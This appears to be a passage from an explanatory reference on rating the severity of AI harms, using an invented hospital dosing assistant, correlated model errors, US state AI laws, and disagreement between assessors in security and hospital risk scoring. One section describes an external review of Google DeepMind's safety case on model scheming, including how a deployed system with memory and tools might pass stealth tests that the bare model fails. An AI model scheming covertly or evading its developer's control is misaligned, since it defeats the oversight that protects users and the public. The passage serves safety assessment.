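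Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 résumé-job pairs, then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose interviewees at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer instead used a model picked at random, around 20% got none. The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem, because 20 careful human recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants. But the simulation shows how a small disadvantage with one employer can become a serious one when the others use similar models.

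The most relevant result for the hospital is that a model acting as judge scored less accurate models too highly, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The hospital can't use the 60% figure to estimate how often a second model would miss the assistant's wrong doses, since the figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The hospital could find out by showing the second model the 200 wrong doses from last year and counting how many it accepts.

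*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Possible causes include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar designs. The models may also have seen some of the answers in training. The measure also inflates the correlations, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome and all three models face the same outcome. For example, three forecasters who answered "50%" every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no training data or design features.

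The most serious challenge to these findings comes from Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Take two models that are each right 80% of the time. If they were independent and all questions were equally difficult, both would be right or both wrong on 68% of them:

$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$

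Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each model answers 60% of the rest correctly. Each is still right 80% of the time, but they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, even though neither model's success on a given question affects the other's.

When Jo and colleagues adjusted data from the same two leaderboards for question difficulty, the unexplained correlation between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs became slightly negative. They don't conclude from this that models fail independently, because if all the models in a sample are similar, a question they all get wrong will look hard even if the cause is a shared flaw. OpenAI's models, for example, seemed unrelated when analysed alone, but correlated once the sample included other companies' models.

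If every available model misreads doses in micrograms, patients suffer the same harm whether micrograms are intrinsically hard or the models learned from the same bad examples. Either way, a second model is a poor safeguard for those doses. The difference matters a good deal for explaining why models fail together, but less for the hospital's severity rating.

### What counts as a single incident in California and New York

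Lawmakers have also faced the choice between single failures and totals. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* regulate developers of the most advanced models. Both define "catastrophic risk", in almost identical words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

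| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |

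The number of victims is enough only if the model also gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyber attack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both laws exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm that the model did not materially contribute to. In New York, a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

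Some reports have a much lower threshold. If a developer loses control of a model and one person is injured, that is a critical safety incident in both states.

Suppose 100 hospital systems, each as large as the invented one, install the faulty update. About 7,500 wrong doses would reach patients and about 75 people would die. Most people would call that one incident, and it passes the 50-person threshold. But it would probably fall outside both definitions however many people it killed, because a misread abbreviation doesn't involve a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. Other laws on medical products and negligence may well apply.

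Neither law's list of definitions explains what makes an incident "single". An earlier draft of SB 53 counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law lowered the draft's threshold of more than 100 victims but also dropped this wider wording. If an AI agent stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over a year, the draft would fairly clearly have counted $2 billion of harm. Under the final text, a developer could argue that these were 2,000 incidents, each far below the dollar threshold.

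Harm from discrimination is even further from these definitions. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws, which focus on bias. The two laws' narrowness isn't necessarily a fault, since they exist to deal with catastrophes. But an assessor who adopted their threshold for general use would leave out the same harms they do.

### Harm that builds up without an event

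Suppose the hospital's assistant writes slightly less complete summaries for patients who don't speak English. The hospital treats 40,000 such patients a year, and 11% of them are readmitted within a month. With better summaries, it would be 10%. That is 400 extra readmissions a year, compared with four injuries from wrong doses. Yet nobody can identify the 400 patients, because another 4,000 would have come back anyway.

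A ward with 400 such patients would have, on average, only four extra readmissions, while its yearly total commonly varies by about six in either direction by chance. The ward's staff would have no reason to report anything, so incident databases would probably contain no record of the increase. Comparing all 40,000 patients with a similar group from before the assistant was introduced would have a good chance of revealing it.

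The harm from lost skills builds up in a similar way. If the pharmacists come to trust the assistant and their catch rate slips from 90% to 80% over five years, the number of wrong doses that reach patients doubles to 40 a year, and expected deaths double from 0.2 to 0.4. The severity of each wrong dose stays the same, and nothing on any particular day would prompt anyone to rate it again. The hospital could plant test errors every year and agree beforehand to reassess if the catch rate drops below, say, 87%.

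*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the same distinction to much larger harms by treating sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks. Leading developers' tests typically cover the sudden kind, along with weapons and cyber attacks. Chin also describes harms caused by several systems interacting, which nobody can trace to any one system.

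### Why the UK assesses AI as a chronic risk

Officials who rate a flood for the UK's National Risk Register can ask how likely it is and how much damage it would do. Those questions don't work for a decline in skills that may already have begun, where it is more useful to ask how fast the decline is and whether anyone can reverse it. The UK government uses a separate method for chronic risks because, it says, they are widespread and ongoing.

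The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis*, which complements the National Risk Register, is its first assessment designed for medium- to long-term risks. It covers 26 risks in seven themes, including technology, security, society and the economy. Because the two documents use different methods, readers cannot use the register's matrix to see whether AI is a bigger problem than flooding, although AI still affects the register's entries for acute risks such as cyber attacks.

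Assessors can still rate a gradual harm over a fixed period. UKHSA, the British health security agency, assessed how likely AI's main risks to health security were to appear within 12 months. These included bias and health inequalities, and loss of trust in government and health bodies. The hospital could likewise rate "400 extra readmissions within a year", as long as it says that this is a total and doesn't compare it directly with the severity of one wrong dose.

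### Choosing the unit

A single failure is easier to manage than the total harm from many. A wrong dose has a date, a patient and a draft that someone can examine, and one team can be responsible for preventing the next. Reporting deadlines also need a starting point. Often no one is clearly responsible for the total, especially when the harm comes from several products and years of small decisions.

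Totals can also make a minor problem look severe, because even small losses add up when a product has enough users. If the assistant wastes one minute of staff time on each of its 2 million summaries, the yearly loss is about 33,000 hours. Whether that is worse than one death every five years depends on how the hospital values time and lives.

But patients experience the total harm, whether the assessor rates one failure or many together. A rating for one event also doesn't account for the number of people exposed, and it can leave out harms such as the extra readmissions. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* discussed the related problem of small inconveniences that compound into catastrophic failure.

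The hospital can use both units if it groups failures by their cause. Ordinary wrong doses get one entry, with the severity of a single error and the expected number per year. The faulty update gets its own entry, because one fault produces the whole batch and one decision can stop it. Unequal summaries get an entry for the yearly total. The hospital shouldn't also count the 75 errors from an update as ordinary wrong doses.

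Someone also has to add up the cases across hospital systems. If 100 systems install the faulty update and the deaths are independent, about 47 will see no deaths, and most of the others will see only one or two. Each could reasonably conclude that it had a small local problem. The developer is in the best position to do the count, but only if its customers report wrong doses that harmed nobody as well as fatal ones.

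## Whether assessors agree and their worst cases hold up

Two assessors can agree on the deployment context, cut-off and unit and still give the same failure different severities. Most of the research on this comes from computer security and hospitals. There is much less research on whether the worst cases people choose turn out to be severe enough.

### Security analysts scoring the same flaw

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use CVSS to score security flaws at work. On average, they had used it for 6.5 years. Each participant scored four of eight problems from short written descriptions. The researchers compared participants' answers to three of the questions that determine a score: where the attacker has to be, whether the attack requires a user to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed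 component.

On the question about spreading damage, participants split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws that the researchers checked. Two analysts picked at random would agree about 52% of the time, which is hardly better than tossing coins. The study measures agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and about 0 if people answer at random. For a question with two possible answers, it is roughly:

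$r = (2p - 1)^2$

Here $p$ is the share of people who chose the more popular answer. A 60–40 split gives a coefficient of 0.04, and the published values for this question run from 0.04 to 0.08. Even if nine in ten analysts agreed, the coefficient would be only 0.64.

These disagreements don't always change the final severity class. For one flaw, which lets an attacker store malicious code on a web page, participants disagreed about whether a user has to act (58% said yes) and whether the damage spreads. If the other answers stay as they are in the US government's database, the score can range from 4.6 to 6.4 depending on those two choices, and all of those scores are "medium" in CVSS.

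But people often changed the severity class when they scored the same flaw again. Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the problems, and 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed class. The share of participants who changed at least one rating was higher, at 68%, because each person rescored two problems. There were 27 increases and 24 decreases, so people hadn't simply become stricter.

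Wunder and colleagues chose the flaws partly because experts had told them that these cases cause arguments, so assessors may agree more on ordinary flaws. Assessors at work also often have colleagues check their scores, which they couldn't do in the survey. But the researchers didn't measure agreement on how much harm an attack does, because that depends so much on context. Harm is the part of CVSS closest to severity as this reference uses the word. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge it, compared with 20 times for the other three questions together. Agreement on harm could therefore be even worse when assessors have only a short description.

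### Hospital teams analysing the same process

Teams that carry out an FMEA have more to disagree about, because they choose which failures to list as well as how to score them. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. The teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

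According to Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, or about 23 and 90 per failure. That is roughly the difference between scoring everything 3 and scoring everything 4 or 5. The teams also disagreed on the top five problems to tackle, so one team wasn't merely stricter than the other. Even where both teams listed a failure, their severity ratings differed, according to Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*.

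*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* is a Sri Lankan study of two teams of pharmacists at one hospital. Both teams scored a failure much like the invented hospital's wrong dose, in which a pharmacist copies the wrong dose or frequency onto a label. One team gave it a risk score of 36 and the other gave it 6, out of a possible 100. Each team reached its scores by consensus, so agreement within a team is a poor guide to what another team would decide. The two teams may still have agreed about severity, because the published scores combine it with frequency and detection, and a severity of 3 could produce both results (3 × 3 × 4 and 3 × 2 × 1).

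Some differences between assessors are also reasonable. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)*, a corrupted spreadsheet for calculating radiotherapy times ranked as the top risk at one institution and 15th at the other. The institution that ranked it lower already had a second check of the calculation, which may have influenced its scores.

Potts and colleagues compared two methods of finding risks at a London service for patients who take the blood thinner warfarin. They matched two groups of five staff by profession and gave both the same diagram of the clinic's work and the same facilitators. The group using a healthcare version of FMEA found 72 risks in six hours, and the group using a "what if" method found 61 in two hours. Fewer than half the risks on each list appeared on the other. The groups differed in both people and method, so the experiment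 can't show which caused the mismatch. The researchers also found it hard to decide when two entries described the same risk, and their agreement on this was only 0.48 at first.

There is less evidence on whether assessors agree about AI harms, but the findings are similar. Agreement was limited between the experts who rated severity for the MIT tracker, and among the coders who flagged plausible worst cases in incidents involving children. Both groups worked from reports of actual events, which is probably easier than choosing a worst case for a system that nobody has used yet.

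### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on "scheming" (covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understood its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

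*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They found that it didn't define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents large enough to "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers needed a more definite threshold, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale.

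The threshold affected one of the reviewers' main objections. Google DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, which is why an AI system would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied with two accidents in which nobody had hidden anything. Whether those accidents count depends on the definition:

| Definition of severe harm | CrowdStrike's faulty update, an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone | Knight Capital's faulty update, more than $460 million |
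|---|---|---|
| The reviewers' $1 billion | Severe | Not severe |
| An invented threshold of $400 million | Severe | Severe |
| "Significantly harm humanity" | Debatable | Probably not severe |

Only the CrowdStrike example works under the reviewers' own definition, but the objection still holds because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. However, Google DeepMind could reject both examples under its looser wording, and neither side could show that the other was wrong.

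The reviewers also couldn't tell what system the safety case covered. The safety case was for "internal deployment", which might mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the memory, tools and other software around it. The reviewers drew up their own description of a deployed system with 11 parts, and Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

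How much the tests prove depends on that boundary. Tests of the model are relevant evidence for a claim about the model alone. But in a whole system, memory could help the system learn about its surroundings over many sessions, and other software could link harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence. The system might then pass a test of stealth that the model fails. The boundary mattered less to how cautious the reviewers wanted Google DeepMind to be. They judged that the case needed very rigorous evidence either way, because even Google DeepMind alone develops models with effects around the world.

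The review has its own limits. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias, and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research. A different team might have chosen another threshold, but nobody has repeated the review to check.

### Comparing predictions with recorded incidents

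Shebl and colleagues checked the two antibiotic teams' work against 22 incidents that staff at the same hospitals had reported over three years. Staff had rated every incident the researchers compared as "no harm" or "minor harm". The FMEA teams mostly scored the severity of the matching failures at 5 to 7 out of 10, and their highest score was 8, which stands for a major injury. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams were perhaps "presuming the worst effects".

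The teams' ratings were therefore high enough to cover the recorded harm, but this is weak evidence that they were right. Only 13 of the 22 incidents matched a failure the teams had listed. If 1% of such incidents were fatal, there would still be an 88% chance of no deaths among 13, so we can't tell from the record whether the teams were too pessimistic.

The other nine incidents are more worrying. In seven of them, a patient had missed a dose. Neither team had listed missed doses as a failure, so neither had rated their severity. The incidents happened before the FMEA meetings, so the teams could have found missed doses by reading their own hospitals' reports.

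Potts and colleagues found a similar gap at the warfarin service, where the new lists overlapped little with the risks staff had found through earlier investigations and interviews. Incident reports also miss a lot, so neither source can replace the other. An assessor could start by reading the last few years of reports and checking that each type of incident has an entry.

### The UK's plan for an influenza pandemic

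The UK's planning before Covid-19 is probably the best-known failure of a reasonable worst case. In its 2017 National Risk Register, the government described an influenza pandemic that might make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. In a separate entry on new infectious diseases, it gave a figure of up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

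The influenza scenario allowed for that many deaths, but the scenario for the kind of disease that occurred was too mild by a factor of at least 2,000. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned mainly for influenza and had paid too little attention to preventing a disease from spreading, as opposed to coping with its effects. The Inquiry recommended that governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios.

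The government had already changed part of its approach. Since 2023, the register's pandemic entry has not been limited to influenza, and a risk can have more than one scenario, though each scenario is still a reasonable worst case.

A hospital could make the same mistake with AI if it rated the severity correctly but prepared for the wrong cause of death. Suppose it correctly decides that the worst plausible outcome of a faulty discharge summary is death. It imagines an overdose of a blood thinner and installs a limit on high doses. That limit would not protect a patient who dies of a clot because the assistant left the blood thinner out.

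The comparison has limits. People study this case because the planning failed, so it can't show how often reasonable worst cases fail. Relying on one scenario is even riskier for AI assessors, who usually have very little history to draw on, whereas influenza planners had a century of records. But a hospital can add a second scenario in an afternoon, much faster than a country can change course after building its stockpiles and plans around influenza.

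### Ways to improve the ratings

Written reasons are easy to ask for, and Wisakanto and colleagues include them in their method. None of the studies above tested whether giving reasons makes assessors agree more, but it does make the cause of a disagreement easier to find. In the CVSS survey, one participant treated a flaw in Adobe Acrobat as a network attack because the harmful file "comes from the network". Another treated it as local because the flaw isn't in the software that handles the network connection. A manager can settle the question by reading both comments, but not from the scores alone. Another participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force a low score, which nobody could have learned from the score itself.

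Some evidence supports using reference examples, but it also shows how easily people ignore them. Two of the flaws in the survey came from the official CVSS collection of worked examples, which explains the answers, but about 30% of participants differed from the official answer on one and 40% on the other. Around 30% had never read the official documents. Participants who used the documents while scoring did better by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, while years of experience with CVSS made no difference. This wasn't an experiment, and careful people may be more likely to look things up. Wunder and colleagues suggest putting better guidance into the online calculator, which 77% of participants use, and this would be easy to try.

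Assessors also seem to agree more when the failure is described concretely. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres scored failures in radiotherapy. At first they often disagreed because they had read the descriptions differently. They rewrote each failure as a specific scenario, and the spread of scores narrowed. They also discussed the failures at the same meeting, and there was no comparison group, so the discussion may explain some of the narrowing. Either way, "The assistant writes ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner" is a better entry than "dosing error".

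Each physicist also scored every failure alone before the group discussed it, and nobody had to change a score afterwards. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case also recommend individual assessment before discussion, to avoid groupthink. They base this mostly on their own experience, because the doubts they each wrote down at the start together included many of the problems they later analysed in detail. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a team's agreed severity scores differed from the average of its members' own scores. The procedure therefore matters, but the difference doesn't show which scores were more accurate.

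Independent ratings are most useful when people make unrelated mistakes. If three assessors each have a 70% chance of choosing the right one of two severity classes, a majority vote will be right 78% of the time, and with five assessors 84%. But a vote makes things worse when most people share a misunderstanding. In the CVSS survey, 57% thought a question about "availability" included access to data, although the official guidance says it covers only the operation of the service. Asking more people would have made the wrong answer look more certain, so a reference text was the better remedy.

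Someone also has to combine the ratings, and the rule can matter more than the discussion did. Rangel and colleagues tried three rules on the final list of 63 failures, with the traditional risk priority number and with the car industry's newer "action priority" table:

| How they combined the nine physicists' scores | High-risk failures, action priority | High-risk failures, traditional method |
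|---|---|---|
| Average of all scores | 8 | 24 |
| Highest score anyone gave ("worst-case") | 38 | 30 |
| Highest severity, lowest occurrence, average detection | 7 | 30 |

"Worst-case" here means using the most pessimistic physicist's rating for each score, not the worst plausible outcome for a patient. Rangel and colleagues thought the newer method was less sensitive to differences between raters, but its count rose from 8 to 38 when they changed the rule. The traditional count looks steadier partly because that method always selects the top quarter of failures, whatever their scores. A team should choose its rule before it sees the scores and keep the individual ratings, so others can check how a different rule would have changed the result.

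Using several scenarios is the remedy with the most dramatic example supporting it, the pandemic, but that example shows only that relying on one scenario can fail badly. Potts and colleagues similarly recommend using several methods and data sources to find risks, because each of theirs found risks the others missed. Two or three scenarios that would need different safeguards, such as an overdose, a missing drug and a faulty update, are probably more useful than ten versions of the same overdose.

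An organisation can also measure its own consistency. The hospital could ask five pharmacists to rate 20 failures alone, then rate them again three months later without seeing their earlier answers. If a pharmacist changes eight or nine of the 20 severity ratings, they are about as inconsistent as the CVSS users were, and the hospital shouldn't let a difference of one severity class decide whether it installs a safeguard.
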